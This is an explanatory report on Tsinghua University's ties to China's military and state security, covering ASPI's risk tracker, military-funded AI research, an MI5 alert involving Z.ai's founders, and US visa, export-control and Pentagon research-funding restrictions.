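# Tsinghua University's Military Links and Western Scrutiny of Its AI Ties

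## Tsinghua's defence research and its rating by an Australian institute

Tsinghua University is a public research university in Beijing and a leading centre of Chinese research on artificial intelligence (AI). Foreign writers often call it "China's MIT", and its graduates include many Chinese leaders, among them President Xi Jinping. Its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs Track II dialogues on AI, which are regular international talks between experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments. The university also does research for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and trains staff for the country's weapons makers. Foreign universities and governments therefore have to judge how much this defence work matters when they consider working with a Tsinghua computer science group or policy centre.

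### How a civilian university takes part in defence work

The policy behind much of this work is military-civil fusion, China's national strategy of sharing technology, people and facilities between its civilian and military sectors. In *China Defence Universities Tracker*, Alex Joske (2019), then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes the policy's reach into higher education. He notes that President Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007 and that Xi later made it a national strategy and took personal charge of the commission that directs it. Other countries also use their universities for defence. MIT, for example, runs Lincoln Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Defense. Joske acknowledges this but cites the scholar Lorand Laskai, who judged the Chinese effort more far-reaching than its American equivalent. Joske also cautions that the policy has drawn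 some universities into military work more than others.

A university needs security credentials to take on classified defence projects. The state issues them to whole institutions in three classes, which correspond roughly to top secret, secret and confidential. More than 150 Chinese universities held credentials by November 2017, and Joske's team identified eight with the highest class. Tsinghua obtained the middle class, secret, in 2007. That date comes from ASPI's profile of the university. An undated copy of the profile survives in a data file at CIRCL, a computer-security centre in Luxembourg.

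The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), which oversees China's defence industry, also brings universities into defence work. It signs "joint construction" agreements with the bodies that run them, usually the Ministry of Education or a provincial government. It then funds defence-related subjects, supports new defence laboratories and helps academics join military projects. Joske counted 101 such agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities, with at least 38 of the agreements dating from 2016. SASTIND and the Ministry of Education have jointly supervised Tsinghua since at least 2012, though this does not mean that every department does defence work.

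Much of the research happens in dedicated laboratories. Joske's team found more than 160 of them in civilian universities. Their English names can be misleading. A laboratory that the Ministry of Education has approved for defence research usually appears in English as a "B-category" key laboratory or just as a ministry laboratory. The phrase "fundamental science" in a title often marks another class of defence laboratory. Ordinary laboratories also receive military money, and ASPI reports that a range of Tsinghua's key laboratories and institutes have received some.

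It is unclear how much money Tsinghua's defence research involves. ASPI's profile of the university does not give the share of its research budget spent on defence, which could be small or large. At Harbin Institute of Technology, one of seven universities with deep roots in the defence industry, that share was 52% in 2018.

Universities also supply staff to the defence sector. Since 2007 the Chinese government has run a National Defence Science and Technology Scholarship, under which weapons makers or the nuclear weapons programme sponsor about 2,000 students a year, who must work for their sponsor for five years after graduating. About 200 of these students each year are Tsinghua postgraduates, according to the profile.

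### The ASPI tracker and its four risk levels

ASPI, a think tank in Canberra, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in November 2019. The database rates Chinese institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk according to their closeness to the military and security services. The risk is that a foreign partner's research or resources could serve Chinese military modernisation or other state goals without the partner's knowledge.

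ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) lists the main factors in its rating matrix: the number of defence research topics and defence laboratories, the level of partnership with the defence industry, the type of agency that supervises the university, and known or alleged cases of espionage and similar misconduct. More of any of these raises an institution's risk rating. Analysts can add other considerations case by case. They rated Shanghai University high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial claims in the South and East China seas. ASPI's public account of the method does not give each factor's weight, so outsiders cannot recompute a rating.

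In 2019 the top risk category held 92 institutions. Most were there because of the kind of institution they were: 52 belonged to the PLA, eight belonged to the security or intelligence services, and 12 were defence conglomerates. The other 20 were civilian universities. Another 23 civilian universities were rated high risk, and 44 medium or low. Joske's team knew of only eight universities with top-secret credentials, so at least 12 of the 20 in the top category must have been placed there without top-secret credentials that the team could identify. A secret-level clearance like Tsinghua's therefore did not keep a university out of the top category.

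In September 2025, ASPI expanded the tracker to more than 180 institutions and added material to over 60 profiles, covering partnerships with Russian research bodies, rankings in critical technologies, corporate ties and new research centres with possible military uses. It also revised its ratings. *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, attributes the revision to dozens of leading universities having deepened their research partnerships with state-owned weapons makers since 2019. A university's rating could therefore have risen in 2025 without any new scandal.

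Tsinghua's risk level is hard to establish. Joske's report lists Tsinghua among the universities supervised by SASTIND, but it gives only totals for the risk categories, not a rating for each university. The copy at CIRCL includes the text of Tsinghua's profile but no risk level. The current rating is not public because ASPI has put most of the tracker behind a paywall. ASPI explains in *Help & Support* that it needs the income to sustain the project and that others often republish independent research. The three free profiles are those of Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University.

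Harbin and Peking University offer a rough comparison. ASPI rates Harbin as very high risk, with a top-secret clearance, and Peking University as high risk, with a secret clearance. Peking University has the same clearance as Tsinghua and is also supervised by SASTIND. These similarities aren't enough to determine Tsinghua's risk level, because ASPI also counts alleged misconduct, and it has linked Tsinghua to cyberattacks.

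### The evidence against Tsinghua

ASPI's briefest statement of its case about Tsinghua is in *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, the Strategist article that announced the tracker. According to the article, Tsinghua hosts at least eight defence laboratories, one of which works on air-to-air missiles. It also says that the nuclear weapons programme sponsored 40 of the university's doctoral students in 2013, and that the university's internet servers have links to cyberattacks around the world, including attacks on Tibetan dissidents. The evidence for some of these claims is much stronger than for others.

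The most solid part of ASPI's profile, which CIRCL hosts, is its list of eight laboratories, named in English and Chinese. Five are university laboratories: one for high-energy radiation imaging in the Department of Engineering Physics, one for high-precision navigation, one for precision instruments and microsystems, one for military AI, and one whose name combines military-civil fusion with "peak technologies" for national defence. The other three are joint laboratories with industry. One partner makes satellites and another makes aviation instruments. The third, which works on air-to-air guided missiles, is an institute of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state conglomerate that supplies the PLA's military aircraft.

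The joint laboratory's title refers to "measurement and control", which could mean anything from test equipment to guidance, and the profile describes no project or product and gives no founding dates for any of the eight. The list does show that particular units do defence work and that the university has let joint laboratories with weapons makers use its name. Eight is a small number compared with the 390 research institutions Tsinghua had in spring 2018, although military funding, as noted above, reaches beyond the eight.

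The launch article's claim that the nuclear weapons programme "sponsored" 40 doctoral students in 2013 needs a correction. In its more detailed profile, ASPI writes that the programme "planned to sponsor" 40, citing documents that Tsinghua published. The profile does not confirm how many students took up the places.

Tsinghua has openly advertised its wider relationship with China's nuclear weapons programme. The programme's main body, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, designs and makes the weapons. In May 2013 it held a recruitment talk at Tsinghua for a summer placement scheme. The academy's notice for the event, *中国工程物理研究院暑期社会实践活动* (2013), describes the academy as the country's only base for developing nuclear weapons. Tsinghua signed a strategic cooperation agreement with the academy in 2014 and set up a joint postgraduate training base with the academy's materials institute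 in 2016.

*定向生招生简介* (2015), an admissions brochure from Tsinghua University's Department of Engineering Physics, describes a related scheme for undergraduates. On admission, the student signs a three-way contract with the university and the academy. The academy pays for tuition and accommodation, plus a stipend of 5,000 yuan a year. In return, the graduate must work for at least five years in one of the academy's units in Sichuan province, and the academy keeps the degree certificate until then. Anyone who leaves early must repay the academy's costs on a sliding scale and pay a penalty of 80,000 yuan. All 257 students from the 2000 to 2009 intakes who qualified to graduate were assigned to the academy's Sichuan units, 158 of them after graduate study.

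There were only 17 places for the academy in 2015. A parallel scheme for the China National Nuclear Corporation, which builds civilian power stations and also does military work, has taken about 60 students a year since 1996, according to another Tsinghua brochure. But the 2015 brochure describes recruiting contract students for national defence as a strategic task of the whole university, with a target of 10% of each year's intake, and lists missile, ordnance and aviation conglomerates among the employers. The evidence on training therefore concerns the university as a whole rather than a single department. None of it is specific to AI, though five of the academy's places in 2015 were in electronic information, which covers computing and signal processing.

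The cyberattack allegation is the weakest of the three as evidence about Tsinghua. It originated in *Chinese Cyberespionage Originating From Tsinghua University Infrastructure* (2018), a report by the US security company Recorded Future. The company's analysts were studying a backdoor, or hidden program, on a Tibetan group's web server. It opened for three minutes every hour and accepted only connections with an unusual combination of settings. Between May and June 2018, the analysts saw 23 attempts to connect to the server, all from a single internet address in a range registered to Tsinghua. Every attempt used the wrong settings and failed. The analysts could not tell whether the person behind the attempts knew about the backdoor or was just probing the server.

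The same address also scanned other networks. It made more than a million connections to networks in Alaska between April and June 2018, with a surge just after the state's governor had led a trade mission to China. It also probed organisations in Kenya, Brazil and Mongolia, as well as the German carmaker Daimler. Such scanning is used to find weaknesses in a network and is a common first step towards a break-in, but is not itself a break-in. Recorded Future judged with "medium confidence" that the Chinese state had directed the scanning, mainly because the timing matched China's economic interests. Apart from the backdoor, the company found no malware at any of the targets.

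The analysts thought the address was probably a gateway or proxy, a shared exit point that hid the actual machine, so the user could have been a member of staff, a student or an outsider with access. The Reuters report *Chinese hackers targeted U.S. firms, govt after trade mission* (Bing and Stubbs, 2018) quoted an unnamed Tsinghua official who called the allegation "baseless" and said they had never heard of the matter. The evidence shows that somebody used Tsinghua's network, but it does not identify a Tsinghua unit or show that the university authorised the activity.

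### Objections to the tracker and its use to an AI researcher

An obvious objection to ASPI's tracker is that its funders have an interest in drawing attention to Chinese military links. ASPI is a Commonwealth company controlled by the Australian government, and Australia's Department of Defence has long funded it. The US State Department helped to pay for the tracker's launch in 2019. ASPI answers that it produces the tracker independently and under its own editorial standards. Its sources are a better defence, since they are mostly Chinese university and government web pages, and Tsinghua's own brochures support ASPI's general picture of defence training. The funding matters more for wording and emphasis. The launch article made Tsinghua look worse by describing a planned sponsorship as if it had already happened and by calling failed connections and network scans "cyberattacks".

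Such things are also harder for outsiders to check than they were in 2019. Some of the Chinese pages that ASPI had cited disappeared after the launch. ASPI keeps the dead links, with a note, because some are the last public trace of facts such as a university's clearance level. The paywall also makes checking harder.

The Tsinghua file is weakened by the age of its evidence. The clearance dates from 2007, the doctoral places from 2013 and the network scans from 2018. ASPI updates the file regularly, and during 2026 it added a Tsinghua institute for brain research and neurotechnology and five research centres in robotics and embodied intelligence. It listed them under research centres and dual-use technologies, a heading for work that could have both civilian and military applications. Being listed there does not prove a military contract. Newer sections can also rely on old events. An article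 in The Strategist about Chinese research ties with Iran, for example, cites a 2013 announcement that Iranian universities would send 50 doctoral students to Tsinghua.

The use of one label for a whole university is a harder problem, because it covers the missile laboratory, the medical school and CISS alike. ASPI replies that the tracker is "not a blacklist" and that users should fit it to their purpose. It gives the example of a small college planning a summer language course, which has less to worry about than a large research university. But a label can still outweigh the details of a project. Times Higher Education reported that the University of Technology Sydney had ended joint research with a Chinese maker of military electronics. James Laurenceson, who headed the university's institute on relations with China, said that Australia's defence department had authorised the work and that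 a review had found only fundamental research. He attributed the end of the partnership to a changed geopolitical climate.

A high rating gives a foreign AI researcher reason to ask questions before starting a joint project. Unlike US export controls, it has no legal force. It also cannot show whether a given professor takes military money or whether a given method would help a weapons designer, and ASPI says the tracker is not for profiling individuals. Joske advised universities to consider both the partner and the possible uses of the technology, and to avoid joint work on any technology that is also a defence research area for the Chinese institution. ASPI lists AI as one of these areas for Tsinghua, so the advice, taken literally, rules out joint AI research with any Tsinghua laboratory, including those with no known military ties. It applies much less clearly to a conversation about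 AI safety in which no technology changes hands. Someone considering a particular collaboration would learn more from the laboratory's Chinese name, the funders acknowledged in its papers and the employers of its co-authors than from the university's rating.

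## Tsinghua's AI research for the military and state security

Most of the defence work in ASPI's profile of Tsinghua is not specifically about AI. For AI, some of the best public evidence comes from the university's own leadership. On 8 June 2018, You Zheng, then a vice president of Tsinghua, published an article on military-civil fusion in AI that described the university as "duty bound" to serve a national strategy for making China an AI superpower. The article appears in English in *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

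### Military money for AI research

According to You, Tsinghua's AI research dates back to 1978, when its computer science department set up a teaching and research group on AI. His main example of current work was the team of the computer scientist Zhang Bo, which had taken on a project with more than 100 million yuan (then about $15 million) in funding. The funder was the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA.

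The project's title refers to AI theories and key technologies for future human-machine cooperative combat. CNAS puts "combat" in brackets, but the Chinese title uses *zuozhan*, the ordinary term for combat operations, so the project's military purpose is clear. The tasks are less clear, because human-machine cooperation could mean drones that fly alongside piloted aircraft or software that helps a commander choose between plans.

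You also praised the team's more general research, including its work on Bayesian learning and on adversarial attack and defence. In Bayesian learning, a system assigns probabilities to possible explanations and revises them as data arrive. An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input, such as a few pixels in a photograph, to cause errors in a neural network's output, and defences make such errors less likely. The team won all three titles in an international competition on adversarial attack and defence that Google convened.

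This kind of work is hard to classify as civilian or military. The same published paper can provide methods for helping a carmaker's vehicles recognise defaced road signs and for helping an air force's target recognition withstand an enemy's decoys. But You listed the competition and the combat project as achievements of one team, and did not say that the military had paid for the competition entry.

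Because You was advertising Tsinghua's usefulness to a national strategy, he had a reason to play up its military work. Still, he named the funder, the project and the approximate sum, and a senior university official is unlikely to have invented a grant from the military leadership. His account is good evidence that the team received military funding for AI, but much weaker evidence about results, because he described no system that the combat project had produced or that the PLA had adopted.

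The same caution applies to the military AI laboratory that You said the Central Military Commission had entrusted to Tsinghua. It is presumably the military AI laboratory on ASPI's list, but ASPI may have learned of it from You, so the two accounts may not be independent. There is reason to think the laboratory was set up, but its budget, staff and results do not appear to be public, which makes its importance hard to judge.

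You also argued that military and general AI share the same basic theory. If he was right, almost any advance in machine learning at Tsinghua could eventually help the PLA, including work by people who have never taken military money. That is a concern for foreign partners, but turning a general method into a military system takes military data, engineering and testing, which a theoretical paper does not supply. The PLA can also read any published paper, whoever its co-authors are. The argument is stronger for unpublished methods, shared code and hands-on training, where the foreign partner may be passing on something the PLA could not download.

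### What contract notices show about scale

Counting contracts gives a rough measure of how much Tsinghua matters to the PLA's AI effort as a whole, which one large grant does not establish. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts AI-related contracts using notices in which the PLA announced the winners. Keyword searches and a large language model identified 2,857 such notices published between January 2023 and December 2024.

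A second round of automated extraction recorded the bidders, winners and prices, and the team checked a subset by hand. The team found 3,789 organisations that had bid and 1,560 that had won at least one contract. Where a subsidiary's website named its parent, the team credited the contract to the parent. It then studied the 338 organisations with two or more contracts, dividing them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

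Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The leading companies were conglomerates in military electronics, aerospace and ground weapons. The leading research institutions included parts of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of defence-oriented universities that includes Harbin Institute of Technology. Tsinghua belongs to neither group, and McFaul and colleagues do not name it in their summary of the main suppliers.

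Tsinghua may still have won a contract, because a university with a single award would be among the 1,560 winners but outside the 338 that the team examined closely. The team also found that some research institutions without well-documented defence links had won contracts for AI products with clear military uses, so a civilian reputation is a poor guide to whether a university supplies the PLA.

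Nontraditional vendors, two-thirds of them founded after 2010, made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other categories. Tsinghua has many spin-offs, but the team would have credited a spin-off's contract to the university only if the company itself named Tsinghua as its parent. A count of the university's own contracts could therefore miss military work by companies that its professors had founded. Adding all those companies' contracts to the university's total would be just as misleading, because a founder's former employer may have had no part in the work.

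Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The grant that You described was nearly 60 times as large. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%, although McFaul and colleagues report it as 16%. They compared only those months because a set of contracts from early 2023 was missing.

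Public notices leave out a great deal. The dataset contains no classified documents, so it almost certainly understates what the PLA buys, and it is not presented as representative. A supplier that wins an open tender can also gain access to later contracts that the PLA offers by invitation or to a single bidder. A research grant like the one to Zhang's team might never produce an award notice, because the state is paying for research and not buying a product. The method therefore works better for finding suppliers of equipment and software than for finding universities that do early-stage research, the kind of work that You described.

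The label "AI-related" is also broad, covering language and vision models, autonomous vehicles, virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing. A logistics database and a target-recognition model would each count as one contract in the total, so understanding how a university contributes to Chinese military AI would require reading its individual contracts.

### The state-security institute and the founders of Z.ai

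In 2026 concern extended from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. On 30 September MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued a public "espionage alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reproduces the alert's main passages. MI5 said that CGTRI had "very strong ties" to the ministry and that its primary purpose was to fund academic research that would improve the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 academics based in or linked to Britain had contributed to CGTRI-funded projects on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside other messages or objects).

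China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and protested to the British government. Press accounts of the alert give MI5's conclusions but not the intelligence behind them, so outsiders can do little to check either side's claims. MI5 did not accuse the academics of knowingly helping spies, and said that many of them and their institutions would have dealt with CGTRI in good faith.

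The alert makes ignorance a weaker defence. Britain's National Security Act of 2023 makes it an offence to give material help to a foreign intelligence service, and covers people who ought reasonably to have known they were doing so. According to Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), anyone whose research has CGTRI support can now be expected to know about its links to the ministry. ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that security minister Dan Jarvis also wrote to university heads, asking them to ensure that their staff "end all arrangements" with the institute.

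Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that four co-founders of Z.ai, an AI company with roots in Tsinghua, had taken part in a project that CGTRI partly funded. The four were Li Juanzi, Tang Jie, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng, now the company's chief executive. According to EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026), Bloomberg relied on a 78-page project report. The project ran from January 2018 to December 2021 and had an approved budget of 2.94 million yuan, or about $440,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The other funder was the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major state funder of civilian research. EconoTimes does not give CGTRI's share.

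The researchers proposed AI systems that would search social-media posts for emerging events and find links between people. Software can detect an event by looking for a sudden cluster of posts about the same place or subject. It can map relationships by extracting names from text and recording which people appear together, who replies to whom, or who belongs to the same organisation. News agencies and disaster-relief teams use event detection, and academic search engines use relationship mapping to show who has written papers together. An intelligence service could combine them to spot a protest early and identify the people around its organisers.

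That possible use is why CGTRI's involvement is troubling. However, Bloomberg described the project's proposed capabilities, and EconoTimes notes that this is not evidence that anyone deployed the tools. MI5's alert did not mention Z.ai, the four founders or their project. The company and the founders did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, so it is unknown whether they dealt with CGTRI directly or knew of any link to the ministry.

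It is also uncertain how far the project was Tsinghua's own. It began in 2018, before Z.ai was founded in 2019, so it cannot have started as a company project. Li has the clearest link to the university. Her Tsinghua profile lists work from 2018 to 2021 on analysing people and China-related events with several sources of data. The dates and subject fit the project closely, although the profile does not mention CGTRI. Tang's academic career began well before the project. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* (2026) describes him as a teacher more than a decade ago, but this does not establish his exact post between 2018 and 2021. The accounts of Bloomberg's report identify Xu and Zhang only by their roles at Z.ai. The evidence connects four people to a project with CGTRI money, but it does not show that the university's leadership approved a relationship with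 the Ministry of State Security.

Foreign researchers have difficulty finding out where a partner's money comes from. MI5 urged those who work with Chinese institutions to establish who ultimately funds their projects. Wonkhe doubts that British universities have the information to do this, since the country has no national database of international research collaborations and an overseas partner's original funder is very hard to trace. A foreign partner who asked in 2018 who funded the Z.ai founders' project could have been told, truthfully, that the National Natural Science Foundation did, and not have learned about CGTRI. Even a full answer might not have helped, because CGTRI also uses the English name China Academy of General Technology, and MI5's public warning came eight years later.

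## US limits on visas, exports and research with Tsinghua

ASPI's rating of Tsinghua has no legal force. Separate US laws and orders govern which Chinese researchers may enter the United States, what US companies may export to China and which joint research the Pentagon may fund. Tsinghua's status differs under each.

### Visas

On 29 May 2020 President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese citizens from entering on F and J visas, the usual visas for students and visiting researchers. It applies to those who have ever studied at, worked for or taken funding from a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Undergraduates are exempt, as are permanent residents, spouses of US citizens and researchers in fields that the US government considers harmless. The rule therefore mainly affects graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in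 science and engineering.

It is unclear whether Tsinghua counts as such an organisation. You Zheng's 2018 article on the university's military-civil fusion work suggests it does. But the proclamation defines military-civil fusion more narrowly than Chinese officials do, as action by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the military. A university can do defence research at home without acquiring or diverting foreign technology. The State Department has not published its visa officers' list of institutions, and no US official appears to have said publicly whether Tsinghua is on it. Tsinghua graduates have continued to start US doctorates since 2020, so officers are evidently not refusing everyone from the university, though they may still refuse some applicants because of their field or laboratory.

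The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the rule's first few months. Remco Zwetsloot, Emily Weinstein and Ryan Fedasiuk of CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Since the list is secret, any such estimate depends on guesses about which universities are on it.

The proclamation has no end date, and President Joe Biden kept it in force. In May 2025, during Trump's second term, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. Neither announcement repealed the proclamation. By October 2026 some of the pressure in Congress had shifted from visas to research. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan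 Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Pentagon to bar researchers funded by the China Scholarship Council, a state body, from all research it funds. According to IANS's *US Congressman asks Pentagon to widen list of PLA-linked institutions* (2026), the ban would cover even people not named in the research grant. It would not stop them from entering the country.

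### Export controls and Z.ai

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods, software or technology. In January 2025, the department added Zhipu (the Tsinghua spin-off now called Z.ai) and several of its subsidiaries. Tsinghua University itself was not on the list at the time. The department said the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but did not name a military customer or a product. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

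The listing applies to the companies, not to the university where their founders worked. A US supplier needs a licence to sell controlled chips to Z.ai, which officials will refuse by default. Sales to a Tsinghua department come under the general rules for China. These require a licence for many products if the buyer will put them to military use, and since 2022 they have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to any Chinese buyer. Reuters reported in January 2024, citing tender documents, that Tsinghua had still bought about 80 of Nvidia's A100 chips since the 2022 restrictions. The purchases do not show that anyone used the chips for military work.

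Published research mostly falls outside export controls, so an American can usually write an open paper with a colleague at Tsinghua without a licence. Sharing unpublished technical details may require one. For open research, who funds the American's work matters more than export controls.

### The Section 1286 list

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, keeps a list of foreign research institutions under Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act. The amended law gives several grounds for listing, any one of which is enough:

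- a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or espionage
- operating under the direction of a country's military or intelligence services
- recruiting foreigners to pass on knowledge for military or intelligence purposes, or hiding links to defence or intelligence agencies
- a serious risk of improper transfer of unpublished research, data or technology

The last ground is the broadest, because it concerns a risk and not a past act.

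For several years the list worked mainly as a warning. Section 215 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, now bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research at a university in collaboration with a listed institution or its employees. "Fundamental research" here means basic and applied work whose results scientists normally publish, so the ban covers open science, not just secret or sensitive projects.

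A decision matrix from the Department of War (2026) goes further than the act. It also forbids the use of a listed institution's equipment and applies the same ban to 12 other government lists, including the Entity List. The previous year's matrix referred to only four lists in all, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. An Assistant Secretary can waive the act's limit for an individual grant if doing so serves US national security.

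The latest update, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026, despite the year in its title, and names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Frontado (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, counted 88 in mainland China. The additions included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of the country's best civilian universities. The Pentagon said it had confirmed that the institutions engaged in activities that made US-funded research more likely to be misappropriated, but Frontado notes that it did not give its evidence against individual institutions.

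The only part of Tsinghua on the list is CISS, the policy centre that runs AI dialogues. None of the eight defence laboratories in ASPI's profile of Tsinghua appears, although the Pentagon has listed single laboratories at other universities, such as one at Shenzhen University, without listing the university itself. The list also includes the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, the nuclear weapons body that recruits Tsinghua students.

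To close this gap, Moolenaar asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in October 2026 to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the Pentagon's list, which would roughly double it. AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026), a Reuters story, confirms that Tsinghua is one of the 58. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026), gives the grounds for the universities as a group: joint administration or support by SASTIND and, more generally, military research, procurement and ties with the defence industry.

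SASTIND's role is a weak ground on its own, because SASTIND is a civilian agency and its supervision does not show that a university operates under military direction. Tsinghua's grant from the Central Military Commission and its joint laboratory with a missile institute are better evidence, but they do not show that the university has misused American research. The committee would find it easiest to use the law's last ground, the risk of improper transfer, which leaves the Pentagon wide discretion.

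The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the request for Tsinghua. On 19 October it said only that it would keep updating the list "as appropriate". On 28 October, in *Pentagon Designates Confucius Institutes A National Security Threat* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed a decision by Hegseth that concerned the Chinese-funded language and culture institutes rather than Tsinghua.

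### The same project with Fudan and with Tsinghua

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university asks the Pentagon to fund open research on protecting image-recognition systems from adversarial attacks. The proposal names one partner in China, who will help design the experiments.

If the partner works at Fudan, the Pentagon cannot fund the project without a waiver. The ban covers all the university's employees, including those who have never done military work. Running the experiments on Fudan's computers would also break the rules. The American could drop the partner and apply again, but reviewers would still consider any paper the two had written together in the past five years. Reviewers check whether the co-author's institution is on a list at the time of the review, so a paper from 2023 became a risk factor when the Pentagon listed Fudan in July 2026. Such a paper calls for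 "mitigation", and officials decide case by case which steps would reduce the risk. The Department of War says co-authorship alone is not a reason to reject a proposal.

The Section 1286 list does not block a project with a partner in Tsinghua's computer science department unless the partner also works for a listed body. The ban would apply if the partner had a second post at CISS, Z.ai or the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics.

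Even without such a post, the project might need mitigation. If the American university names the Tsinghua partner as one of the project's key people, reviewers will look at that person's funding over the past five years, and Chinese government money is a risk factor. Under the matrix, a civilian science grant counts the same as one from the Central Military Commission. The Pentagon's list of harmful talent programmes includes the Changjiang Scholar professorship, a prestigious state award for academics. The project would need mitigation if an American researcher on it had recently written a paper with a participant in such a programme, and a researcher who was actively taking part in one could not receive the grant.

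The rules therefore bar a Fudan partner with no military ties but might allow a Tsinghua partner whose team has military funding. If the Pentagon accepts Moolenaar's request, it will treat both universities the same way, which would be more consistent but would not help it distinguish between laboratories.

### Berkeley's withdrawal and the Pentagon's review

One of Tsinghua's closest American partnerships ended before the funding ban. Tsinghua, the Shenzhen city government and the University of California, Berkeley founded the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute in 2014. It trained graduate students and did research in data science, energy and medicine.

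In July 2023 the Republican chairs of two House committees wrote to Berkeley about the institute. They alleged that the university had not properly disclosed its Chinese funding, including $220 million from Shenzhen's government for a campus, and that its research could help the Chinese military. *CCP on the Quad*, the committees' September 2024 report on American universities' ties with China, argued that joint institutes gave Chinese partners access to the expertise of professors whose work the US government had funded.

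Berkeley replied that its researchers did only work whose results they published openly, and that it knew of no research by its faculty at the institute for any other purpose. This assurance did not cover other people working at the institute. The university also said that, after months of consideration, it had begun to give up its ownership of the institute. In a letter to the University of Michigan, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) wrote that Berkeley made this decision after the report and because of the risks it described. Both accounts could be true, since the committees had been pressing Berkeley for more than a year. Neither the allegations nor the withdrawal established that a particular technology had passed from Berkeley to the PLA.

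In August 2026 the Pentagon put similar pressure on 30 American universities, giving them two weeks to review their foreign ties and end any it considered problematic, or risk losing funding. Citing an unnamed official, Hollingsworth (2026) reported in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were on the list. ClearanceJobs also names Berkeley among the universities believed to be under review. DefenseScoop found no explanation of why the Pentagon had chosen these 30.

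By October all 30 audited universities had satisfied the Pentagon, with more than 80 "termination-related actions" between them. According to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), some of these ended relationships with institutions that were not on the Section 1286 list. This shows that universities under pressure will cut ties that the law allows, so Tsinghua could lose American partners without being listed. The total does not show whether any of the actions involved Tsinghua. After the Pentagon's push, Virginia Tech sped up the closure of a joint programme with Xidian University, which is on the list, according to The Star's *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon’s push* (2026).

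### Restriction or openness

Supporters of tighter limits argue that American taxpayers should not help to arm a rival. Moolenaar said in a statement published in August by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) that joint research with Chinese bodies tied to the Communist Party or the PLA posed "undeniable national security risks". *CCP on the Quad* counted about 8,800 papers with Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors over roughly a decade. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors from China's defence research and industrial base.

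These figures show how common such contact was, but not how much the PLA gained from it beyond what was in the published papers. Work inside a shared laboratory is a greater worry. Kharon, a research firm that studies sanctions and security risks, found that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong had worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, while maintaining research ties with American universities and companies. An American in that laboratory could have helped a missile programme without knowing it. But Kharon does not trace any American contribution to a missile, and the laboratory is not part of Tsinghua.

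The strongest evidence for openness is that many of the Chinese scientists whom the United States trains stay there. A 2022 CSET study found that about 90% of Chinese citizens who had earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in 2017. The pattern seems to hold in AI. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Tsinghua is one of the main places where such people earn their first degrees, so a visa ban on its graduates would probably deprive American AI laboratories of more talent than it denied to China.

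This argument is weaker for some Tsinghua graduates than for others. The 90% figure describes people who arrived before relations soured, and Chinese companies now compete harder for such graduates. China Scholarship Council students normally have to return to China for two years after their studies, so high overall stay rates are weak evidence against Moolenaar's proposal about them. Tsinghua's defence-contract students are also committed to jobs in China. A rule limited to these two groups would keep out far fewer future American residents than one covering the whole university.

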